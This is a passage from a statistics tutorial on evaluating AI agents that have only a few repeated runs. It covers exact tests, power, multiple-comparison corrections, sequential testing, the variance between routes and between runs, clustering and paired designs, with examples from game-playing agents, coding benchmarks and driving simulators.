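For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Ten failures in a row therefore give an upper limit of about 30%.

Without the approximation, the limit is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or 26% for ten runs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warns against concluding that the treatment is harmless. The table above gives 31% for the same result because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

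The formula also gives the number of runs to plan for. To show with 95% confidence that a success rate is below 10%, an evaluator needs 29 runs with no successes. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 such runs, and below 1% takes 299.

The same reasoning applies when no run fails. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on the hardest simulated network give an upper limit of 22% on its failure rate, so the model may be almost perfectly reliable or may fail one run in five. An evaluator would need 59 successes in a row to show that it succeeds more than 95% of the time.

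Far fewer runs are needed to show that a model can complete a task at all. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. If the test worked properly, one success would have been enough to prove that the model can do it. Its success rate is much less certain, with an exact interval of 7% to 65%.

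### Fisher's exact test

On the Grand Archives route, the Naive agent finished two of ten runs and the FSM agent finished five. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, suppose the two agents are equally good. The seven successes could then have fallen anywhere among the 20 runs, and each of the 77,520 ways to place them is equally likely. *Fisher's exact test* counts how many of these ways give a result at least as unlikely as the observed one. If a of the successes fall among Naive's ten runs, the number of ways is

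$$\binom{10}{a}\binom{10}{7-a}.$$

| Successes for Naive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2% | 2.7% | 14.6% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 14.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

Splits of 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 or 7 for Naive are at least as unlikely as the observed one. Their probabilities add up to 35%, so the *p-value* is 0.35. Two equally good agents would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a third of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the agents are equally good.

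The largest gap between two agents on any route is on *Black Myth*, where Naive finished no runs and FSM finished four. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.09 for that gap, so no difference between two agents on a single route is significant at the customary 0.05 level.

With ten runs per agent, the better one needs at least this many successes to reach that threshold:

| Successes of the weaker agent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
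|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes the stronger agent needs | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

If the weaker agent succeeds six times or more, even a perfect record for the other is not enough.

The institute's 32-step test has the same problem. AISI reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, while the earlier version and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in 3 of 10. Comparing the newer version with either of the others gives a p-value of 0.37. Neither comparison shows that the higher-scoring model is better at this test, although other evidence might.

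With very few runs, no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. If each agent makes three runs, the most extreme outcome, three successes against none, has a p-value of 0.10. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sensibly reports no significance test on one benchmark because it had at most five matched pairs of runs there, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625.

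### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

Fisher's test treats the total number of successes as fixed, but a real evaluation fixes only the number of runs. This mismatch makes the test too cautious. With ten runs per agent, two equally good agents would produce a p-value below 0.05 in at most 1.3% of experiments, rather than 5%.

*Barnard's test* lets the total number of successes vary. It ranks every possible pair of success counts for the two agents by the strength of evidence for a difference, usually measured as the gap in success rates divided by its standard error. For each possible shared success rate, it calculates the probability of a pair at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is the highest of these probabilities. *Boschloo's test* does the same but ranks the pairs by Fisher's p-value, and its own p-value is never larger than Fisher's.

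| Successes in ten runs each | Normal approximation | Fisher | Barnard | Boschloo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 5 (Grand Archives) | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0 against 4 (*Black Myth*) | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 3 against 6 (AISI) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The *Black Myth* comparison is therefore significant by Barnard's or Boschloo's test but not by Fisher's. This is weak evidence, because it is the most extreme of 18 comparisons (three pairs of agents on six routes). The p-value of 0.042 would be stronger evidence if the evaluator had planned only this comparison and this test.

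The normal approximation gives the smallest p-value in every row, and there is no good reason to use it with ten runs. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agent failures, had the same problem when comparing two methods that judged the same runs. McNemar's test, which is designed for such paired results, uses only the runs on which exactly one method was right. The exact and approximate versions of the test gave p-values on opposite sides of 0.05, so *CatchBench* uses the exact one.

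Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison, which gives the probability that one agent is better. On Grand Archives, if all success rates were equally plausible at the start (a uniform prior), there is a 91% chance that FSM's true rate is higher than Naive's and a 9% chance that it isn't. The 91% sounds much stronger than the p-value of 0.35, but both come from the same 20 runs. The p-value counts gaps in both directions, and half of it is 0.175. A Bayesian calculation gives exactly the same figure, 17.5%, for the chance that FSM is no better if its prior is equivalent to one extra success for Naive and one extra failure for FSM. With only ten runs per agent, switching from the uniform prior to this one nearly doubles that chance.

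### How many runs a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is its chance of finding a difference that really exists. For two agents with true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and average $\bar p$, the approximate number of runs per agent for 80% power at the 0.05 threshold is

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The first number in the formula sets the false positive rate and the second sets the power.

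| True success rates | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 |
| 20% and 50% | 39 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 |
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 |

If the true success rates on Grand Archives are the observed 20% and 50%, the game study would have needed about 39 runs per agent for 80% power, or about 45 with Fisher's test. With ten runs per agent, the chance of a significant result was 13% with Fisher's test and 25% with Barnard's. Even if the true rates were 20% and 80%, ten runs per agent would give 80% power with Barnard's test but only 64% with Fisher's.

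A developer who only needs to choose between two agents needs less evidence. If their true success rates are 20% and 50%, the better agent finishes more of its ten runs than the other 89% of the time, ties 7% of the time, and finishes fewer 4% of the time. Picking the agent with more successes is a good decision here, even though the result usually won't prove that it is better.

Picking the better system also becomes unreliable when differences are smaller and runs are fewer. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) paired three coding agents with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times on the same machine-learning task. They scored the quality of the finished program rather than its success or failure. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliably detecting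 the differences between agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

### Many comparisons at once

Agents can differ much more on a single stage than on full runs. At the fourth stage of the *Black Myth* route, Naive passed in 2 of 10 runs, while FSM and Full passed in all 10. All three agents had passed the third stage in every run, so none started the fourth from a saved game. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0007 for Naive against either other agent.

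But a reader who picks this stage out of Xu and colleagues' results has chosen it from 108 possible comparisons (six routes, six stages and three pairs of agents). The more comparisons an evaluator makes, the more likely at least one will look significant by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. After correction, the p-value is 0.077, which is no longer significant.

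This correction is stricter than necessary for small counts, because many of the 108 comparisons could never have produced a small p-value. For example, when both agents pass a stage in all ten runs, the p-value is 1. Robert Tarone's 1990 refinement drops the comparisons that could not have reached the corrected threshold, given their total number of passes. That leaves 19 comparisons and a corrected p-value of 0.014. Because the choice of correction changes the conclusion, an evaluator should choose the correction before seeing the results.

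Nine of the 108 comparisons have an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. If the agents were equally good at every stage, Fisher's test would produce fewer than 1.5 such results on average. Some of the nine differences are therefore probably real, and the two at the fourth stage of *Black Myth* are the best candidates. Those two are still weak evidence about full runs, because Naive failed the second stage every time and would not have finished the route even if it had passed the fourth more often.

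*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) tested whether more reasoning effort improved two models on each of 37 tasks. Only one of the 74 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone could produce three or four. Publishing only that task would have made a result that was probably due to chance look like a discovery. *CatchBench* avoids this problem by publishing all 138 of its comparisons with intervals, and it does not use them to claim that one method beats another or that two are equal.

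A single comparison that the evaluator named in advance doesn't need a correction. If the developers of FSM had said before the test that it would do better than Naive at the fourth stage, the p-value of 0.0007 could be reported without correction.

### Pooling across routes

Pooling the six routes gives each agent 60 full runs. Naive finished 4 of them, FSM 12 and Full 7. The pooled intervals are much narrower than those for a single route. FSM's exact interval is 11% to 32%, compared with 19% to 81% for its 5 successes in 10 runs on Grand Archives.

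Fisher's test on the pooled counts gives p-values of 0.058 for Naive against FSM, 0.32 for FSM against Full and 0.53 for Naive against Full. This test pools each agent's 60 runs, ignoring that some routes are much harder than others. A better method compares the agents within each route and then combines the results. For Naive and FSM, this means fixing the total number of successes on each route (7 on Grand Archives, 5 on Irithyll and 4 on *Black Myth*) and calculating how often a random split would give Naive 4 or fewer of the 16. Doubling that probability to allow for gaps in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.041. The three routes that neither agent finished don't affect this result.

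This is the best evidence in the full runs that FSM is better than Naive, but it is weak. Correcting for the three pairwise comparisons between agents raises the p-value to 0.12.

The pooled success rate from the 60 runs estimates the average over these six routes, weighted equally, and a different set of routes could give a different average. Pooling can also hide differences between routes. For example, Full finished one run on Undead Parish and FSM finished none, although FSM did better overall.

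A claim about untested routes needs a different calculation, in which each route counts as one observation. FSM finished more runs than Naive on three routes and tied on the other three. If chance decided which agent came out ahead on each of those three routes, the same agent would lead on all three 25% of the time. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* similarly counts each task as one observation. It ran each task five times but calculates its uncertainty from the 37 task averages, not the 185 separate runs.

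### Stopping early and adding runs

Adding a few runs after an inconclusive result and testing again makes the p-value invalid, because every additional test is another chance for a false positive. With large samples and evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, two equally good agents will appear to differ 8% of the time after two tests, 14% after five and 19% after ten. An evaluator who never stops testing is certain to get a false positive eventually. Stopping as soon as the result looks good is the same mistake, and it also tends to exaggerate the difference.

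Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, simulated pairs of equally good robot policies and repeated Barnard's test as results came in, for up to 500 trials per policy. The false positive rate rose above the intended 5%.

The simplest solution is to plan the tests in advance and divide the 5% between them. For instance, an evaluator can test after ten runs and again after twenty, each time with a threshold of 0.025. The total chance of a false positive is then at most 5%.

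STEP, a method from Snyder and colleagues, allows a test after every pair of runs. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false positive rate. STEP spreads that rate evenly over the trials and calculates in advance which pairs of success counts are extreme enough to stop at each point. It makes this set of pairs as large as it can while keeping false positives within the limit, whatever success rate the two systems share.

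This saves many runs when the difference is large. On a towel-folding task, two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. With a planned maximum of 500 trials, it would have stopped after 23, so setting a high maximum adds few trials. Comparing success rates of 40.0% and 56.4% in simulation was harder and took 131 trials of each policy, at a stricter 1% false positive rate.

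A second method, N-SCORE, also works for partial scores. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe it as a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs, the evaluator multiplies the total $X_n$ by a factor that depends on the two scores:

$$X_{n+1}=\big(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big)X_n.$$

The scores r are between 0 and 1, and ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much each pair of scores can change the total. The evaluator can change ξ between pairs but must choose it before seeing the next scores. If the new agent is no better than the old one, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every pair and stop as soon as the total reaches 20.

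FSM's four successes against none for Naive on *Black Myth* would not have been enough to show a difference. Even with ξ = 1, each success doubles the total, so four successes bring it to 16, which is below the threshold. A fifth FSM success, with still none for Naive, would have taken the total past it.

Partial scores often allow a decision after fewer runs. Using data from the Toyota study, Snyder and colleagues compared two policies on five simulated tasks. STEP, scoring only success or failure, needed 1,280 runs in total, while N-SCORE with partial credit needed 598. For another five tasks on real robots, the totals were 376 with success or failure and 286 with partial credit. On the apple-cutting task, they found a difference in partial credit after 29 runs per policy but had not found one in success after 50.

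The faster answer, however, shows only which policy makes more progress on average. On the larger *SkillHorizon* tasks, the model that met more goals finished fewer tasks, so an evaluator who wants to know which agent finishes more often still has to compare full-run success. Both methods also assume that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same, so they can't correct for a change in the laboratory halfway through.

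### No difference shown and no difference

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two agents are equally good. Naive and Full each finished two runs on Grand Archives, which gives a p-value of 1, the highest possible, but their true success rates could still be far apart.

An interval for the difference makes this clear. Newcombe's method combines the two Wilson intervals. If the observed rates are $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$, with Wilson limits $l_1, u_1$ and $l_2, u_2$, the limits for the difference are

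$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2-\sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-\hat p_2)^2}\quad\text{and}\quad \hat p_1-\hat p_2+\sqrt{(u_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_2-l_2)^2}.$$

| Comparison | Observed difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full and Naive, Grand Archives (2 and 2) | 0 points | −34 to 34 |
| FSM and Naive, Grand Archives (5 and 2) | 30 points | −11 to 60 |
| Newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 (6 and 3) | 30 points | −12 to 60 |

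The first row is consistent with no difference and with a difference of 30 points in either direction. In the other two rows, the agent with more successes could be slightly worse or much better. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), on agents that test computer systems for security flaws, recommends publishing the size of the difference alongside the significance test for this reason. When each agent has only a few runs, a high p-value may mean only that the test had little power.

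Even 100 runs can leave a fairly large difference unresolved. Snyder and colleagues tested a robot policy on placing a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects present more often in one condition than in the other. The policy succeeded in 68% of trials when distractions were less frequent and 59% when they were more frequent, but no sequential test found a significant difference after 100 trials per condition. They don't conclude that distractions are harmless, and they estimate that if the true rates were 68% and 59%, the test would need a maximum of about 500 trials per condition.

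To show that two agents are about equally good, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough runs for the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within that margin. If both agents have a true success rate of 20% and differences under 10 points don't matter, each agent needs about 340 runs for an 80% chance that the 95% interval lies entirely between −10 and 10 points.

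## Sources of variance and how to spend a fixed budget of runs

Comparing two agents on a single route can take hundreds of runs. Most evaluations cover several routes, so the evaluator also has to decide how to divide the runs among them. The best division depends on how much success rates differ between routes, how much results vary between runs of the same route, and whether the conclusion should apply to untested routes.

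### Differences between routes and between runs

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on M routes, with n full runs of each. The agent's true success rate on route i is $p_i$, and these rates have variance τ² between routes. Results also vary between runs of the same route. A single run of route i has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and ω is the average of this variance over all routes.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how the two combine. The success rate measured on one route can differ from the average over all routes because the route is unusually easy or hard, which contributes a variance of τ². It can also differ because n runs measure the route's rate imperfectly, which contributes ω/n. Averaging over M independently chosen routes divides both by M:

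$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\Big(\tau^2+\frac{\omega}{n}\Big).$$

Adding routes reduces both terms, but adding runs per route reduces only the second. With a single route, the variance never falls below τ², however often the agent repeats the route. Extra runs on that route improve the estimate of its success rate but give no information about other routes.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with true success rates drawn evenly from 0% to 100%. The standard error of the average success rate was 7.3 percentage points for a conclusion about similar tasks. For a conclusion about those 20 tasks only, it was 2.0 points, because differences between tasks don't add to the error. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives 2.5 points, which is far too small for the first purpose and too large for the second.

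An evaluator can calculate the standard error for similar routes without knowing τ² or ω by dividing the standard deviation of the observed route rates by √M. This works because the variation in those rates already includes both sources of variance. In the game study, the FSM agent finished 50%, 30%, 0%, 0%, 40% and 0% of its runs on the six routes. The mean is 20%, the standard deviation is 22.8 points, and the standard error for similar routes is 9.3 points. The standard error for the average over those six routes alone is about 4.6 points.

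With only six routes, the standard deviation is uncertain, so a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.57 (from the t distribution) instead of 1.96. The interval for similar routes is −4% to 44%. Pooling the 60 runs gave 11% to 32%, but that interval applies only to the average over the six tested routes.

Even the wider interval is valid only if the routes are a random sample of the ones the evaluator cares about. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

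### Sixty runs on 6, 20 or 60 routes

Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time on average and its success rate has a standard deviation of 20 points between routes, so τ² is 0.04. For results that are either success or failure, τ² and ω add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate. Here that is 0.16, so ω is 0.12. These values are close to the FSM agent's. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for four ways to spend 60 runs:

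| Standard error for | 6 routes, 10 runs each | 20 routes, 3 runs each | 60 routes, 1 run each | 1 route, 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over similar routes | 9.3 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 20.5 |
| Average over the tested routes | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A typical single route | 11 | 20 | 35 | 4.5 |

Running 60 routes once each is best for drawing conclusions about similar routes. For estimating the average over the tested routes, it makes no difference how the 60 runs are divided among them. Measuring how the agent does on each route requires repeated runs, and even ten runs per route leave a large error.

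With one run per route, an evaluator also can't distinguish an agent that always succeeds on a fifth of the routes from one that succeeds one time in five on every route. Three runs on each of 20 routes would usually be enough to tell them apart, and would raise the standard error for similar routes only from 5.2 to 6.3 points. That is a good compromise if the evaluator cares about both the average and the agent's consistency.

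Two runs per route are enough to estimate ω. The chance that two runs of the same route disagree is $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so half the share of pairs that disagree estimates ω. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robot tasks with hidden traps, repeated some attempts under identical conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 got a different result the second time in 6 of 60 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in 20 of 72, so their run-to-run variances were about 0.05 and 0.14.

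New routes also cost something to prepare, as in the game study, where a person had to play each one first. If preparing a route costs as much as c runs, M routes cost M(c + n) runs in total. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when

$$n=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\omega}{\tau^2}}.$$

In the example, ω/τ² is 3. If preparing a route uses as much of the budget as 12 runs, the best number of runs per route is 6. Ten runs per route would raise the standard error by only about 3% for the same total budget, so the exact number matters little. If preparation uses almost none of the budget, the formula gives less than one run per route, so it is best to run as many routes as possible once each.

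### How much repeated runs vary

The largest study of repeated runs on coding tasks is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026). They tested three models with two kinds of agent software on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a real software issue. They ran each of 12 configurations on the full set of tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

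In half of the configurations, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in how a model chooses words. Scores still varied about as much as in the other half, because rounding and the way servers group requests can change a model's output. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens before diverging. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second fixed the problem.

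The median standard deviation of a configuration's score was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much variation, an evaluator who wants 80% power needs about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

Each "run" here is a pass through all 500 tasks, so these numbers don't apply to a single route. Nine runs are 4,500 attempts per agent. Averaging over 500 tasks divides the standard deviation by √500, or about 22, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points for the average corresponds to about 34 points for a single attempt. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement on one route would take about 4,400 runs of each agent.

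Repeating the same 500 tasks also does little to improve an estimate of how well a model would do on other tasks. Using one of the two kinds of software, the model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of the 500 tasks, and its score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The standard error for its success rate on similar tasks is about 2.2 points with a single pass and about 1.9 with the average of ten passes.

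Mixed results are common on individual tasks. The model DeepSWE-preview, with the other kind of software, succeeded at least once in five attempts on 52.9% of tasks and all five times on 15.5%, so its results were mixed on about 37%.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found something similar on four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agent could use published specialist models but had to work out how to run them. The researchers varied the model, the time limit, the information in the prompt and two other settings, and ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each task. In 42% of configurations across the four tasks, the agent submitted an answer in time in some runs but not in others. The share ranged from 18% on astronomy questions to 72% on RNA folding.

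Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and repetition of the same configuration explained the rest. If differences between configurations explain a share r of the variance in single runs, the share for averages of n runs is

$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With five runs it rises to 81%, and Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that about five runs are enough to compare configurations. But their configurations differed widely. Some gave the agent a full recipe for the task, while others didn't name the specialist model.

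Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran agents 52 times on a task of predicting flight delays, and those agents had much more similar scores. Repeated runs of the same agent and model typically had a standard deviation in score of 0.0107, while the best and worst of the six agent-model pairings differed by only 0.0095 on average. Distinguishing those agents would therefore take 39 to 113 runs rather than five. The two studies are consistent, because the number of runs needed depends on how large the differences are compared with the run-to-run variation.

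Their study also shows that many runs of one task can reveal little about other conditions. With about 150 runs per model, a larger model beat a smaller one by seven standard errors on flights from 2006. When they tested the same programs on flights from 2007, the gap fell from about 0.9 to 0.4 run-to-run standard deviations, and the standard deviation itself halved, so the larger model's advantage shrank to roughly a quarter of its 2006 size.

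*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) found that success varied more on longer tasks for the best models, but less for several weaker ones. It tested ten models on 396 tasks, with three repeats and two kinds of agent software, for 23,392 runs in total. With the simpler software, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. The ratio of the variance of success on longer tasks to the variance on shorter ones was above 2.3 for the four best models and below 1 for several weaker ones, so the paper calls a high ratio a signature of capability.

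A simpler explanation is that the variance of a success-or-failure result is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. As tasks get longer, a strong model's success rate falls towards 50% and a weak model's falls further below it. This predicts most of the reported ratios:

| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Reported variance ratio | Ratio predicted by p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
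| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Evaluators should therefore base the number of runs on the success rate they expect, not on the length of the task.

### Sixty stage outcomes from ten runs

Ten runs of a six-stage route give 60 stage outcomes if every run attempts every stage. But outcomes from the same run tend to be alike, as with the kitchen robot in good or bad light. Statisticians call a group of related outcomes like this a *cluster*.

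Suppose each stage outcome has variance v and any two outcomes from the same run have correlation ρ. The sum of m outcomes from one run then has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the run's average, and averaging n runs divides it by n again:

$$\frac{v}{nm}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

Without the correlation, the variance would be v/(nm). The correlated outcomes are therefore worth as much as

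$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, a number known as the *effective sample size*. With ten runs, six stages and a correlation of 0.3, it is 60/2.5, or 24. It would be 60 with no correlation and 10 if all six stages in a run always passed or failed together.

In the game data, for example, FSM failed no stages in four of its ten runs on the *Black Myth* route, one stage in two runs and two stages in four runs. The number of failures per run has a variance of 0.8, but the variance would be 0.5 if the stages had the same success rates and were independent. The 60 stage outcomes therefore gave about as much information as 38 independent outcomes (60 × 0.5/0.8), though this estimate is rough because it comes from only ten runs.

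The effective sample size applies to the mean stage rate. The full-run success rate still comes from ten outcomes, one per run.

Runs of the same route also form a cluster when the conclusion is about other routes. The correlation between two runs of the same route is τ²/(τ² + ω), which is 0.25 in the allocation example. Ten runs on each of six routes therefore give as much information as 60/(1 + 9 × 0.25), or about 18, runs on separate routes. Three runs on each of 20 routes, also 60 runs in total, give as much as 40.

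### Resampling whole runs or whole routes

A bootstrap accounts for clusters if the evaluator resamples whole clusters. For the mean stage rate on one route, the evaluator draws ten runs at random with replacement, keeps the six stage outcomes of each run together, and computes the average. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Drawing 60 separate stage outcomes would break up the runs and usually make the interval too narrow.

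To draw a conclusion about similar routes, the evaluator resamples whole routes, keeping all the runs of each. *DeltaScience* (2026) does this with tasks. It tests 11 combinations of model and harness, running each five times on each of 65 scientific tasks, then averages the five runs for each task and resamples the tasks 5,000 times. The leading system, GPT-6.2 Astra with the Codex harness, scored 61.3 out of 100, with an interval of 51.3 to 70.6.

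More runs of the same tasks would barely narrow that interval. Its width implies that the system's average score per task had a standard deviation of about 40 points across tasks. But the median standard deviation between the five runs of a task, across all systems, was 4.0 points.

Resampling works poorly with few clusters. For FSM's full-run success rate, resampling the six routes gives an interval of 5% to 37%, compared with −4% to 44% from the t distribution. A success rate can't be −4%, but the resampled interval is misleadingly narrow because six routes are too few to show how much routes differ.

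### Paired designs and shared starting conditions

When two agents attempt the same routes, a hard route lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them. If A and B are the agents' average scores, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is positive if the agents tend to find the same routes hard. A paired analysis averages the per-route differences, so it accounts for the covariance automatically.

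In *DeltaScience*, the model HY4 scored 38.3 (interval 30.0 to 46.9) with one harness and 27.3 (20.5 to 34.8) with another. The intervals overlap, but the paired difference of 11.0 points has an interval of 6.7 to 15.4. If the two harnesses had been tested on separate samples of 65 tasks each, the interval for the difference would have run from about 0 to 22. Matching the precision of the paired design would have taken about six times as many tasks.

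The intervals for single systems extended about 6 to 10 points on either side of the score, but the paired intervals excluded zero for 45 of the 55 pairs. If all 11 systems had been equally good, about three of the paired intervals would have excluded zero by chance.

An evaluator can also make two conditions share the beginning of a run. Xie and colleagues tested whether robots do better after a failure if they remember it. Each agent made a first attempt, and if it failed, they ran retries with and without memory after that same failure. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 57 of 102 first attempts. Given up to two retries, it recovered from 36 of those failures with memory and 14 without.

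The difference is 21.6 percentage points across all 102 cases. Both conditions share their first attempts, so luck in those attempts can't favour either one. The standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points, compared with 6.3 for two separate sets of 102 cases. Separate sets would have needed to be about twice as large to give the same precision, and would also have required additional first attempts.

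These standard errors ignore another kind of cluster, the three versions of each of the 40 tasks in *LEAF*. To compare models, Xie and colleagues used a permutation test clustered by task. The test repeatedly swaps the two models' results at random, keeping each task's three versions together, and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed one. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 47.5% of first attempts and Sonnet 5.5 on 26.7%, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001 for this difference.

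Xie and colleagues also compared LEAF-Lite and RPent, two sets of instructions and supporting software for the same model, using a test that treats task versions as independent. Eight versions succeeded only with LEAF-Lite and one only with RPent, which gives a p-value of 0.039. They acknowledge that this ignores the dependence between versions. The eight successes could come from as few as three tasks, and three tasks favouring LEAF-Lite against one favouring RPent would give a p-value of 0.63.

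Pairing helps only with conditions that the agents share. Besides the route, these can include the starting position, the simulator's random seed, the machine and the time of day. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the larger and smaller models on consecutive days, so a change in the hosting service could have contributed to the difference, although they consider this unlikely. Alternating runs between the agents avoids this problem.

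The order of the tasks can also bias measured success. In a pilot by Khanal and colleagues, three models run through free accounts reached their daily limits after the short tasks and before the long ones. The missing runs raised the models' apparent success by up to 15%. A random order would have spread the missing runs over tasks of all lengths.

### Many short routes or a few long ones

Researchers who test self-driving software face a similar choice between fewer long routes and many short ones. *CLEAR* (2026) describes two benchmarks in the driving simulator CARLA. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. The paper that introduced it, *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), criticised testing on fixed long routes with a single driving score.

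Statistically, the short routes are a good choice. They give 220 results from about 33 kilometres of driving, compared with 36 from roughly 54 kilometres for Longest6 v2. They also avoid success rates near zero. One system in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) succeeded on 72% of Bench2Drive's routes. If it handled each situation independently at that rate, it would complete 19% of routes with five situations and 0.1% of routes with 21.

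Short routes also show which situations a model handles poorly. The driving model TCP-traj succeeded on 30.0% of all Bench2Drive routes, but its success rate was 24.3% for overtaking and 51.7% for emergency braking.

The driving score can also vary widely on long routes. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, and *BLUE* (2026) notes that a single serious infraction can lower it substantially. *MeanFuser* (2026) lists a score of 37.31 ± 5.35 for one system on the original Longest6 routes. The system's route completion was 95.18 ± 0.45%, so nearly all of the variation in its score came from infractions.

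The score can reward a car for stopping partway. A car that has driven half a route without an infraction scores 50, but it would score only 36 if it finished the route and committed two infractions that each multiply the score by 0.6. *SimLingo* (2025) explains that this happens only on long routes. A stricter measure, such as full success without infractions, would avoid the problem even on long routes.

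However, the 220 routes are not independent tests of driving skill, because there are five for each of 44 types of situation (*PlanT 2.0*, 2025). If results within a type have a correlation of 0.3, the 220 routes give as much information about performance on new types of situation as 220/(1 + 4 × 0.3) = 100 independent routes.

Running more routes cannot correct a faulty measure either. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found errors in Bench2Drive's comfort score, which mostly measured how long a car stood still. Correcting the score reduced its correlation with stationary time across eight models from 0.97 to 0.06.

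Short routes mainly miss what happens between situations. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* warns that they don't adequately reflect the long-term planning that long routes require. A car that swerves around an obstacle may end up in the wrong lane for the next junction, but a 150-metre route ends before this matters. Like stage tests from prepared starts, short routes are good for comparing systems and finding weak skills, but they can't replace long routes for measuring full-run success.

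An evaluator can use both and compare their results by calculating the horizon residual. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022) describes how to make tiny routes from longer ones by starting just before a junction and ending just after it.

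## A complete report for one route

The information needed to interpret ten full runs of a route can fit on one page. The tables below lay it out for the Grand Archives route in *Dark Souls III*, using the results of Xu and colleagues. "Not published" marks entries that their paper leaves out, and "derived" marks figures that follow from its published numbers.

### The Grand Archives report

| Condition | Entry |
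|---|---|
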